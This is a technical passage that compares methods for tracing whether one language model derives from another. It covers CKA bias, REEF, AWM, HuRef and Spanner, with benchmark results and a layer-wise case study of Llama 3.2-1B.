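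A statistical bias can make CKA high for unrelated models. With $d$ random channels, the dot product of an input's activation vector with itself is about $d$, while its dot products with other inputs' vectors are only around $\sqrt d$ in size. Each model's table of these products therefore has a large, nearly constant diagonal, and CKA for $n$ inputs is near $d/(d+n)$ even if the activations have nothing in common. For 200 inputs and 8,192 channels this is 0.976, the same value that Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured on unrelated random data in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. An unbiased version of the formula lowered it to 0.001.

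CKA can also give unrelated language models high scores because they learn similar things. Tang and colleagues applied the unbiased version to seven separately trained language models, and every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. With randomly reset weights, the same architectures averaged 0.46, so both design and training contribute. REEF, a method that uses CKA to trace models, treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated, so all the separately trained pairs would have passed as related. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was more similar to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

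### CKA on weights

AWM, the method of Zeng and colleagues, also uses unbiased CKA but applies it to weights. It matches the residual channels through the embeddings, then compares the two models' query and key matrices, with the channels taking the place of the inputs. The CKA score is unaffected by any rotation within the attention layer. Even independent models respond similarly to the same sentences, but they have no common channel order, so their weights get low CKA scores. The solver's search for the best channel matching does little to inflate these scores, because it uses only the embeddings and the scores come from other weights.

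With AWM, 45 pairs of independent 7-billion-parameter models had an average score of 0.49% and a maximum of 1.5%. The maximum for 45 pairs of independent 13-billion-parameter models was 0.8%. The fine-tuned and further-trained versions of Llama 2 in the main comparison scored above 96% with AWM. REEF gave a score of 94.8% for Llama 2-7B and OpenLLaMA, which are independent.

Zeng and colleagues then added 60 related pairs, including pruned models and models trained on trillions of further tokens. Ritch later computed the Spanner distance for the same 150 pairs. The table's first results column gives the chance that a random related pair scores as more similar than a random unrelated one. The second gives the share of related pairs the method detects when it is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs.

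| Method | Ranks a related pair higher | Related pairs detected |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 100% |
| Spanner | 0.991 | 97% |
| HuRef | 0.957 | 87% |
| REEF | 0.778 | 30% |

These are good results for AWM, but Zeng and colleagues assembled the benchmark themselves, and its 90 unrelated pairs come from only 20 models. AWM gives no p-value, so its threshold depends on those pairs. Spanner missed two related pairs. Ritch believes one of them is mislabelled, because the benchmark's documentation lists a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, while the model's own description names a different parent.

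The other was Llama 3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from Llama 3.1-8B and then trained at length to imitate larger models. Its Spanner distance from the 8B model was 1.565, almost the maximum. AWM also gave it the weakest score of any related pair, 12 standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs, while all the others were above 100. Yet the gate–up test linked 13 of its 16 layers to specific layers of the 8B model. Comparing layers one by one can reveal the origin of a heavily altered model even when a single score for the whole model barely detects it.
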